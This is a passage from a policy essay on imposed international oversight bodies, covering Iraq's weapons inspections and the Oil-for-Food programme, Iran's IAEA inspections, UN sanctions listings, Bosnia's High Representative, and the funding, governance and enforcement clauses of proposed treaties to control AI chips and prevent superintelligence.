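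Critics object that this pressure falls hardest on weak states, and the record largely supports them. Most grey-listed countries are developing economies that had little part in writing the rules. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Nor did it list the United States after assessors gave the country the lowest mark for identifying the real owners of companies in 2016. The formal criteria explain the American case, since one bad mark is not enough for a listing. Even so, a bank can stop dealing with a small country much more easily than with the United States.

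In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on rich countries, places with large financial sectors and its own members. The poorest countries will usually face review only if they pose a significant risk, and they get up to two years to improve before a possible listing. This addresses part of the complaint about fairness, but it does not reduce the harm that listing does to a small economy.

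The objection also matters in practice because large economies can hold out. A regime could bring in a hundred small states without affecting the one or two its sponsors most fear. Grace periods and financial help make exclusion fairer to small states, but they do little to bring in large ones.

### Force

Threats of force got UNSCOM into many places that Iraq had closed to it. According to The Conversation, UNSCOM's first head, Rolf Ekéus, was good at choosing times when the Security Council would back a threat, and Iraq gave way often enough that there were fewer air strikes than warnings. American, British and French planes attacked Iraq in January 1993, after it had barred UNSCOM's aircraft and challenged the no-fly zones over its territory. UNSCOM's flights resumed within days.

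This approach depended on a reasonably united Council. By February 1998 the United States and Britain wanted advance approval for sustained bombing if Iraq broke its deal with Annan. The Los Angeles Times reports that France refused to support anything that could make military action automatic.

In August 1998 Iraq declared that UNSCOM must either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had placed the duty of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled the evidence. On 31 October Iraq ended all cooperation. It backed down two weeks later, when American bombers were already in the air.

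On 15 December UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and that night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of bombing that damaged missile factories and other targets. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return, also accusing it of spying, and the search for weapons stopped for almost four years. Threatening force can keep inspections going if the state gives in, but carrying out the threat ended them in this case.

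Iraq accepted inspectors again in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and UNMOVIC started work later that month. It found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. In March 2003 Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision.

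The military deployment that had persuaded Iraq to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors also limited the time they had to work. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but keeping a very large invasion force in the Gulf was expensive, and sending it home would have made the next threat less believable.

Whether more time for inspections would have prevented the war depends on why the United States wanted to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the main motive was to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it was to preserve and extend American dominance. More convincing inspections might have averted the invasion if the main motive was security, but if it was dominance, no finding about weapons would have been enough, just as no disclosure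 would have satisfied Albright in 1997.

### Disarmed but not believed

After the invasion, it quickly became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). In its main report in 2004, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear-weapons programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Investigators found only chemical munitions from before the 1991 war and work on missiles that exceeded the range limit. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons capability after sanctions ended, largely because he feared Iran.

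The inspections and sanctions had therefore disarmed Iraq without convincing the governments that mattered most. UNSCOM's 1999 account shows why doubt persisted. Iraq said that soon after the war it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the gas would since have decayed anyway. But when inspectors tested a dozen similar shells in 1998, the mustard was still 94–97% pure. Inspectors had also found no remains of about 50 missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, and no records for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel. Albright told her audience that Ekéus believed Iraq very probably still had a working Scud force, but Iraq had none.

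Each gap in Iraq's account of its weapons could mean a hidden weapon or a missing record. Iraq's obstruction made hidden weapons look more likely, but obstruction is good evidence of them only if a disarmed state would behave differently. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed the weapons, because it had earlier lies to cover up and a president to protect, and it did not want Iran to know how weak it was. Inspectors could not easily distinguish this from the behaviour of a government hiding a stockpile.

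An inspectorate can reduce this problem at the start by insisting on witnessing the destruction of weapons and by offering a period in which officials may correct false declarations without penalty. Sponsors can also agree on how much uncertainty they will accept. No country can account for every shell it made during a long war, so without such a limit, a state that has lied once may never be able to prove that it has stopped lying.

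Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had almost the opposite experience. The Allied commissions destroyed tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, and in the mid-1920s the German army could not have fought France. But its officers were preserving the knowledge needed to build one that could. They kept the forbidden general staff going under another name, and a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines. From 1925 German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the commissions had no right to go.

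The Allies had also promised, under Article 429, to withdraw from the Rhineland in stages if Germany faithfully carried out the treaty. In January 1925 they refused to leave the first zone, around Cologne, because inspectors had found violations. They left a year later, after Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties, although disarmament disputes remained. In early December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed Germany's secret military work with the Soviet Union. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their military commission.

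In both Germany and Iraq, the sponsors' wider relations with the state counted for more than the inspectors' findings. The Allies granted Germany relief despite its evasion because they wanted a settlement with a republic that they hoped would last. Iraq was refused relief even though it had destroyed its weapons, because the United States wanted Saddam Hussein gone. The Allies' leniency also did harm, since Germany's hidden training and design work helped Hitler to rearm quickly after 1933.

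### Iran after the bombing

The same problems have recurred in Iran, which, like Iraq, had accepted nuclear inspections under a safeguards agreement before the Security Council imposed further duties on it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, after it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States then bombed its main enrichment sites. The attacks led to a complete suspension of inspections, according to the IAEA (2025). An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access took effect on 2 July, as the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025) records.

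Iran then restored some access. In September, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) reported. Iran continued to allow such visits until the next war but kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, according to the IAEA (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

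On 14 September Grossi said the agency had carried out almost no inspections in Iran for more than six months. The exception was a June visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). Inspectors were at Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. But Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is not the main danger.

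Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms are at one site but does not know how much survived in total, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

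Iran says it cannot safely open the bombed sites. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) points out that the IAEA itself withdrew for safety reasons, and argues that treaty law allows a state to suspend obligations that have become impossible to perform. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026) that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear-safety reason to stay away and that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

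Iran's argument is reasonable while bombs are falling, but weaker during a lull. It also does not explain why Iran has not reported on its uranium, which it could do without letting inspectors into damaged buildings. Iran's better reason for silence is that a list of surviving material and its locations could help an attacker choose targets. Bombing therefore gives a state a new reason to hide even material it does not plan to use. In November, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for guarantees of confidentiality.

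On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because both can veto it. The Council has already used much of its available pressure, because the earlier UN sanctions returned in 2025. Russia and China do not accept that those sanctions are in force.

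Diplomacy has not restored access either. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but a 60-day period for talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions ended on 17 August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency must condemn the strikes before it could demand access to the sites, as Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that independence was worth the cost of American sanctions, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM acknowledges costly impact of US sanctions*. He also said that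 talks remained possible.

In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, Charles Duelfer, who was UNSCOM's deputy head and later led the Iraq Survey Group, considers whether the Iraq model could work in Iran. He expects the war to end with a political agreement and intrusive inspections. The 1991 arrangement is attractive for that purpose because inspectors could go anywhere, the end of the oil embargo depended on their report, and the terms were part of a ceasefire, so non-compliance could bring renewed military action.

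Duelfer also doubts that the Security Council would create another UNSCOM, or that the IAEA could take on coercive powers while answering to so many governments. An inspectorate run by the United States alone would need some international component, which he suggests a new organisation might provide. Inspectors would have to account for material among destroyed buildings, lost records and unexploded bombs, possibly with hostile armed groups nearby, and he expects a significant risk of casualties.

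Iran is also in a stronger position than Iraq was in 1991. No foreign army has defeated it on the ground, and it has closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which gives it something to bargain with. It has reason to doubt a promise of sanctions relief, because the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Inspectors with UNSCOM's powers would not remove that doubt. Iran would need early relief that no single government could easily reverse.

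## Holding the body to account and closing it

Iran's fear that inspectors' information could help an attacker choose targets has a precedent in Iraq. From 1996 UNSCOM's inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraq's security services to learn how Iraq warned sites of upcoming inspections. The inspectors could not decode the recordings, so they passed them to American, British and Israeli intelligence. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this operation to spy on the people around Saddam Hussein. In March the *Post* described a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials responded that they had helped UNSCOM at its request, to uncover hidden weapons.

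That may have been largely true of the radio recordings. But many of the units that hid weapons documents also guarded the president, so a record of their movements was useful both to an inspector and to someone planning an air strike. American and British aircraft hit several of these units' bases in Operation Desert Fox. Iraq had good reason to think the targets came from UNSCOM, though the strikes do not prove it.

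UNSCOM could not easily have refused governments' help, because it had no satellites and little cash, and governments lent it most of its staff. Loaned inspectors were still paid and promoted by their home governments, so even honest ones answered to both those governments and UNSCOM.

The Security Council designed UNMOVIC partly to end this dependence. According to the UK Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, governments could give the new body intelligence but could expect none in return. The UN was to recruit the inspectors itself, and they would work under its rules on impartiality. The inquiry also says a College of Commissioners controlled UNMOVIC, but Resolution 1284 only asked the college to advise UNMOVIC's head on policy and reports. Some commissioners were serving government officials, so governments still had influence through the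 college, though it was spread among more states.

The redesign largely solved the problem of divided loyalty, and UNMOVIC's inspections caused no comparable scandal. Revenue coerced from Iraq's oil sales made this possible by letting UNMOVIC pay its own staff, which made the inspectors less dependent on the governments that had sent them.

The drawbacks are harder to measure. A government that gets nothing back has less reason to share its best information. The inspectors' few finds in Iraq are poor evidence that intelligence agencies held back, because there were no weapons of mass destruction to find. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, later said that inspectors found anything at only three of the sites the agencies had suggested, and never such a weapon. UNMOVIC also had to train a new roster of inspectors, because many of the people who knew Iraq's files best had worked for their governments.

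### What the Volcker inquiry found

The Oil-for-Food Programme lost its standing after widespread allegations of corruption. In April 2004, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to investigate. The committee reported that more than 75 staff from 28 countries conducted over 1,100 interviews and collected 12 million pages of documents.

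The Independent Inquiry Committee's last report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), set out Iraq's methods. According to the United Nations auditors' summary, Iraq collected $228.8 million in surcharges from 139 companies involved in buying its oil. It also took more than $1.5 billion in kickbacks, disguised as fees for transport or after-sales service, from 2,253 companies that sold it civilian goods. The total was a little under 3% of the programme's oil sales, but more than three times what the weapons inspectors received. Iraq earned several times more by smuggling oil outside the programme, which Council members knew about and tolerated.

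Some of the corruption was inside the UN. The committee found that Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, had corruptly benefited from Iraqi oil allocations that he requested for a trading company. He denied wrongdoing. A procurement officer had solicited a bribe from a bidder. The committee found no evidence that Annan had influenced a contract won by a company that employed his son, but it criticised the one-day internal inquiry that followed press reports.

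Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee thought that poor management had done more damage than personal dishonesty. The Security Council's sanctions committee had kept some operational control, so, in the inquiry committee's words, "neither the Security Council nor the Secretariat leadership was clearly in command". Managers could divert auditors from awkward subjects. The account for the UN's own administrative costs was due about $1.4 billion of oil money, but the UN's internal auditors examined it only once. The escrow bank had a conflict of interest, because it served the UN while arranging payments for private oil buyers. The inquiry committee credited the programme, however, with maintaining minimum standards of nutrition and helping to deny Saddam Hussein weapons.

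Iraq paid for the inquiry. The Council approved $30 million for it from the programme's administrative account, over Baghdad's protests, according to The Washington Times (2005). By the end of 2007 the cost had reached $38.4 million, according to United Nations accounts, nearly as much as UNSCOM had spent in its first two years. Iraq's ambassador, Samir Sumaidaie, complained that outsiders were treating his country's money as a "slush fund". He had spent months asking for a full account of what the UN held and had not received one.

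Iraq paid for the inquiry, but UN members should have paid for it through their dues, because it mainly investigated how the UN had handled Iraqi money. Paying would also have given them a reason to want better controls next time. There was a case for charging Iraq, because its previous government had organised most of the fraud and its new one could use the evidence against the companies involved.

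### Who should audit the money

The UN's external auditors, who come from the national audit offices of three member states, gave the Iraq escrow accounts a clean opinion for 2004 and for 2006–07. These opinions are consistent with Volcker's findings, because an auditor can confirm that a payment matches a contract without discovering that the buyer and seller agreed on an inflated price. To discover that, someone also has to compare contract prices with market prices and ask suppliers what else they paid.

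After the invasion, the Council used Resolution 1483 to direct Iraq's oil income into a new Development Fund for Iraq, which the US-led occupation authority controlled until June 2004 and the Iraqi government controlled afterwards. An International Advisory and Monitoring Board oversaw the audits. Its members came from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and an Arab development fund, and Iraq later gained a seat. The board used commercial accounting firms, which addressed their reports to both the board and the Iraqi government, as in the Development Fund for Iraq accounts for 2006.

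The auditors of the Development Fund for Iraq found it easier to trace money into the fund than out of it. An early KPMG audit concluded that all known oil proceeds had been properly accounted for, according to Globalnyt's *Rapport*. But the occupation authority had not kept complete records of the contracts that American agencies signed, so the auditors still could not verify the outstanding commitments at the end of 2007. By then the Iraqi ministries were spending the money, and the UN's representative on the board called their financial controls deficient, according to UN News' *UN official says financial controls on Iraqi oil proceeds ‘deficient’* (2008).

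The board started too late to restrain the occupation authority. Its members and the authority did not agree on the board's terms of reference until October 2003, and KPMG began work only in the spring of 2004, shortly before the handover. The board could expose bad spending but not stop it. It was still a better model than the UN's internal auditors, because it published its findings and did not answer to the people who spent the money. Nearly $180 billion went into the fund, according to UN News' *Nearly $180 billion transferred to Iraq fund, says UN report*. In 2011 the board's work passed to a Committee of Financial Experts that Iraq's cabinet had created.

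An auditor of coerced revenue should therefore be independent of both the sponsors and the overseen state, though both should receive its reports. Giving Iraq a seat made sense once it had a new government. A vote on the audit would have let Saddam Hussein's government help supervise the search for kickbacks it was taking itself.

### People punished without a hearing

Imposed oversight can also harm individuals. In October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no hearing and did not show him the evidence. The European Union implemented the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

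A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required. The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It said it was reviewing an EU regulation, not a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out UN obligations. Because nobody had told Kadi the case against him, the court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but it left the freeze in place for three months.

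The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 its highest court upheld a ruling that annulled the second listing too. The judges held that at least one of the reasons had to be specific enough and supported by evidence, and that none of those given to Kadi met that standard.

The Council's resolutions still bound EU governments in international law after the judgments, so governments now risked having to disobey either the Council or their own courts. This gave them a strong reason to seek reform. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. At first she could only inform the committee. Since June 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came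 off the UN list in October 2012 after the ombudsperson reviewed his case.

This reversal of the default matters more than the office itself, because under the old rule a single government could keep someone on the list by objecting. The safeguard is still incomplete. Governments can withhold secret evidence from the ombudsperson, the Council can overrule her, and she deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State group. People on other lists have had less protection. Resolution 1483 required governments to freeze the assets of senior figures from Saddam Hussein's Iraq and transfer them to the Development Fund. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had denied one of these figures, Khalaf al-Dulimi, a fair hearing, because Swiss courts had refused to examine why he was listed.

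Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a similar problem with the Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the 1995 Dayton Agreement that ended the Bosnian War. Since 1997 the High Representative has had the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and remove officials, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, used them to remove about sixty Bosnian Serb officials and politicians in one day, and none could appeal to a court. Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006, in a case about two earlier dismissals, that people removed in this way were entitled to an effective remedy. The next year Ashdown's successor issued an order barring challenges in Bosnian courts to High Representatives' decisions.

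### How UNMOVIC ended

Iraq's new government asked the Council to end UNMOVIC's mandate in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007. Sumaidaie said that UNMOVIC's staff "go to courses and keep looking at photos". The Council agreed in June 2007, 27 months after the first request.

Iraq had rejected the original exit test, set out in Resolution 1284. The inspectors were to draw up a work programme within 60 days of starting in Iraq and later report when their monitoring system was fully operational. If Iraq cooperated in all respects for 120 days after that report, the Council could suspend sanctions. The Iraq Inquiry says Iraq rejected these terms because the resolution did not clearly define cooperation and offered no certain end to sanctions.

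By 2007 the inspectors could not have completed their list of tasks. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that 25 forbidden missiles and 326 missile engines remained unaccounted for, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. He also no longer knew where most of 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses were. He said that a "residue of uncertainty" was unavoidable and that the Council had to judge whether to accept it. South Africa wanted the Council to base its decision on a UN assessment, but the Council relied heavily on a letter from the American and British foreign ministers and on the commitments of Iraq's new government. The Council was probably right about the weapons, but the two governments that had invaded Iraq were poor sources on whether the inspectors' work could end.

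The inspectors' account held $345.9 million at the end of 2004. The figures below combine several sets of UN accounts and letters, including the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of $200 Million from Escrow Account* and Ban's (2007) *Letter dated 7 May 2007 from the Secretary-General*.

| Use, 2005–2007 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Returned to Iraq through the Development Fund | 265.1 |
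| Iraq's dues and arrears to the UN and related agencies | 26.5 |
| Repaid to Germany for help to UNSCOM | 23.9 |
| UNMOVIC's other net costs, after interest | 24.1 |
| Left at the end of 2007 | 6.3 |

Iraq therefore got back about three-quarters of the balance in cash, and another 8% or so paid bills it owed anyway. The Council returned most of the cash, $200 million, in June 2005, which shows that it could return a surplus long before it agreed to close the body.

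Germany also benefited from the closure. The UN had recorded only the small disputed debt for its helicopter flights, but Resolution 1762, which ended the mandate, let governments reclaim their early contributions before the rest of the money went to Iraq. The UN paid Germany $24.5 million in all, including the recorded debt. Iraq therefore bore the cost, some fifteen years later, of help that had looked like a subsidy to the inspectors.

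Oil-for-Food took even longer to wind up. The Council ended the programme in November 2003, but four years later 210 letters of credit (banks' promises to pay suppliers), worth $656 million, were still outstanding, though all had expired. The UN would not pay until Iraq confirmed that goods had arrived, and some Iraqi officials allegedly demanded money from suppliers for the paperwork. The UN also kept $187 million in reserve because Iraq had not agreed to cover claims against the UN. The Council declared the matter finished only in 2017, after the last $14.3 million in the administrative account went to Iraq, according to Iraq Business News' *Iraq "Fully Implements" Chapter VII, Oil-for-Food Program* (2017).

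### Bosnia's unfinished conditions

Bosnia has had a High Representative for almost 31 years. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, supervises the office, and the council's Steering Board chooses who holds it. In 2008 the board set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office, known as "5+2". The objectives included dividing public property between the levels of government, making public finances sustainable and strengthening the rule of law. One condition was a pre-accession agreement with the EU, which Bosnia signed that June. The other was that the board judge the situation in Bosnia positively, based on full compliance with Dayton.

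These conditions are better than none, but they have serious flaws. Nobody can say when the rule of law is strong enough, and the last condition depends entirely on the overseers' opinion. Several of the objectives also need agreement between parties that want different things. Bosnian Serb leaders want the office gone but resist giving the central state control over public property. Politicians who see the office as protection against Serb secession would lose that protection if the list were completed. Each side can therefore keep the office open by refusing to compromise. Tanja Topić, an analyst in Banja Luka, told European Western Balkans in *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026) that Bosnia's politicians have shown they need a guardian, because reforms go backwards when decisions are left to them.

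In May 2026 Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced that he would leave. He had hoped to finish when the 5+2 programme was complete, but said that Bosnia had not carried out key reforms (Karadza 2026, *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*). In June the Steering Board could not agree on a successor. The United States insisted on the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, whom most EU members of the board would not accept (Spahic 2026, *Europe and US clash over name*). On 30 June the American diplomat Louis Crishock became acting High Representative (BSS 2026, *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy*).

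The sponsors now say they want to close the office. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said so in Sarajevo and said the United States shared that position, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). But the office's autumn report to the Security Council recorded no progress on the objectives and conditions, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. Russia and China again questioned why the office still existed. After the Steering Board's latest meeting, Crishock said he would stay until its members agreed on a successor, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. They had not agreed on one as of early December 2026.

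Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has suggested appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. A deadline would put pressure on the overseers, who have had little reason to hurry. It might also encourage Bosnian Serb leaders to wait for the office to close, so the board would have to decide beforehand which of the office's decisions would remain law afterwards.

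### Writing the exit before the body starts

An imposed oversight body should have an end date from the start, but an end date doesn't solve the problem of the veto. A permanent member can block the renewal of a body that has one, as happened with the North Korea panel, or hold up the closure of a body that has none, as happened with UNMOVIC. The UN Compensation Commission offers a model for avoiding this. Its Governing Council, which had the same members as the Security Council, could decide most matters by nine votes, with no veto. The founding resolution for an inspectorate could let a similar council extend or end the mandate, up to a fixed limit of perhaps ten years. The permanent members would have to give up their veto over that decision in advance, which they might refuse to do for a state they cared about.

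Letting the overseen state end the arrangement is simpler, but it works only with a government that the sponsors trust. When the Security Council extended the mandate of the US-led force in Iraq for 2008, it set a final date and promised to end the mandate earlier if Iraq asked, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting on Iraq's Request, Extends 'for Last Time' Mandate* (2007). Saddam Hussein would have used such a clause to end UNSCOM's work immediately.

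The exit criteria should cover actions that the overseen state can take by itself and that inspectors can check. For example, the resolution should require the state to destroy specific missiles in front of witnesses, rather than to "cooperate in all respects". It should also specify how much missing material the sponsors will tolerate and who certifies the result. If the inspectors can no longer work in the country, as in Iraq after 2003, an outside panel should decide by a set deadline, using the evidence available.

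The body should return any surplus every year without a vote. If the Council had let UNMOVIC keep only the equivalent of one year's spending, UNMOVIC would have had to return about $329 million at the end of 2004. The sponsors should decide at the start which of their contributions are gifts and which are loans, so that old bills do not appear when the body closes. An outside auditor should be in place before the first payment, with the power to question suppliers and publish its findings. Member states should pay the auditor's fees.

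Before publishing its findings, the body should show them to the overseen state and anyone it accuses by name, and let them respond. Volcker's committee had a procedure for giving people notice of adverse findings, so a serious investigation can do this. Inspectors may need to conceal a source's identity or delay the notice until they have secured the evidence. If the body can also freeze assets or dismiss officials, a right of reply is not enough, and an independent reviewer should be able to lift the measure unless the body's governing council votes to keep it.

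## What proposals for AI oversight say about outsiders and money

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, so its founders could settle its powers, budget and end date in advance. Researchers have published several draft treaties and plans since 2023, and governments began seriously discussing an oversight body in 2026. Most of the proposals focus on members' obligations, and few explain who would pay. They differ sharply on what should happen to a state that refuses to join.

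### Why the proposals control chips

Developers build an AI model in a training run, during which computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic. People can copy training methods and finished models as files, but a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers.

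Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore base their verification on chips. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 of them would take

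10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years at full speed.

This margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years the same 16 chips could reach in nine days a capability that had taken them two years. The plan therefore also restricts research into better methods, although Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

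Computing capacity is also very unevenly spread. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. A regime based on chips would mostly restrain two countries, but it would have more leverage over the others because they import most of their chips.

### Two drafts from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, works on the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Its leaders believe that ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In 2025 the institute produced two drafts of an international agreement to prevent this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, available online, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds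 It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues published the other draft, a model agreement, in November. The two drafts share most of their technical rules but differ on who governs and who pays.

The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Nobody would have a veto. Eight votes would be enough to order an inspection of a suspected site in any member state, including the United States or China. The state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, though it could object to individual inspectors.

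All parties would fund the agency through assessed contributions, on "a scale derived from the UN assessment scale". The council would set the scale's floor and ceiling, and a conference in which each party had one vote would adopt the budget. If every UN member joined, the United States and China would owe about 42% of the dues on the current UN scale, so the agency would depend on them much as the IAEA depends on its two largest payers. However, they would have only two of the council's 15 votes. The funding clause contains no penalty for late payment.

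Members could also make voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping other members use safe AI. That help would depend on these contributions because the draft has no fund like the Montreal Protocol's. The draft also provides no compensation for owners when the agency orders them to switch off their chips.

Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of just the United States and China. The council could add members later. Its decisions to act would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections. The money would come from "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council", on a scale set by the council. Other states could join without paying dues. The council might invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote.

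There are good reasons to charge only the states that decide. No state would owe money for a budget it had no say in, and poor states would have no financial reason to stay out. But if the two powers split the bill equally and one stopped paying, the body would lose half its income. Either power could also cut off the body's funding without owing anything by refusing to agree on the next budget, because the draft has no rule for continuing the old one. Russia closed the North Korea panel in a similar way, by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

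The vetoes would also weaken inspections where they matter most, in the United States and China. The council has to approve a challenge inspection, so as Article III is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, while a smaller party could not. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two countries check on each other through their own intelligence services. That may reassure both of them, but it gives the other members little evidence that the two are keeping the rules.

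### What happens to states that never signed

Both drafts open by allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. They deny these chips to non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Since the treaty would not bind non-parties, the rule would legally bind the members that make and sell chips.

Article VI of the book draft sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales to other parties and "a presumption of denial" for sales to non-parties. Parties would also need the agency's authorisation to sell non-parties any other advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made with a 28-nanometre process or anything newer. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, so the rule covers many of the chips in phones, cars and hospital equipment. Withholding these chips would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, and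 the agency would need a good reason each time it refused a sale.

Export controls cannot remove chips that a non-party already has. For those cases, Article XII of the book draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", if there is credible evidence that it is trying, or about to try, to build ASI in violation of the treaty. A party could sabotage the work by hacking, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, follow milder steps such as sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft forbids annexation and using such actions as a pretext for regime change. The party taking action must say publicly what would make it stop.

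These limits are sensible, but a single government could decide that the conditions were met, and the council would review the action only afterwards. Only a party may file a complaint about misuse, so a non-party state that had been bombed could not file one.

The evidence required is also weaker than it looks, because under Article II anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be aiming at ASI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which people use for ordinary writing and programming, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. A non-party that trained a similar model could be suspected of trying to build a weapon against humanity.

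The draft treaty bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a reading that few governments accept. Its parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. An outsider makes no such promise and might retaliate, and some possible outsiders have nuclear weapons.

A state would not regain its freedom by leaving the treaty. The book draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it "remains subject to Protective Actions". This would stop a government from joining to obtain chips and then leaving with them, much as North Korea left the NPT after building up its nuclear programme. But a government that doubted the agency's fairness would have to consider that joining is almost irreversible.

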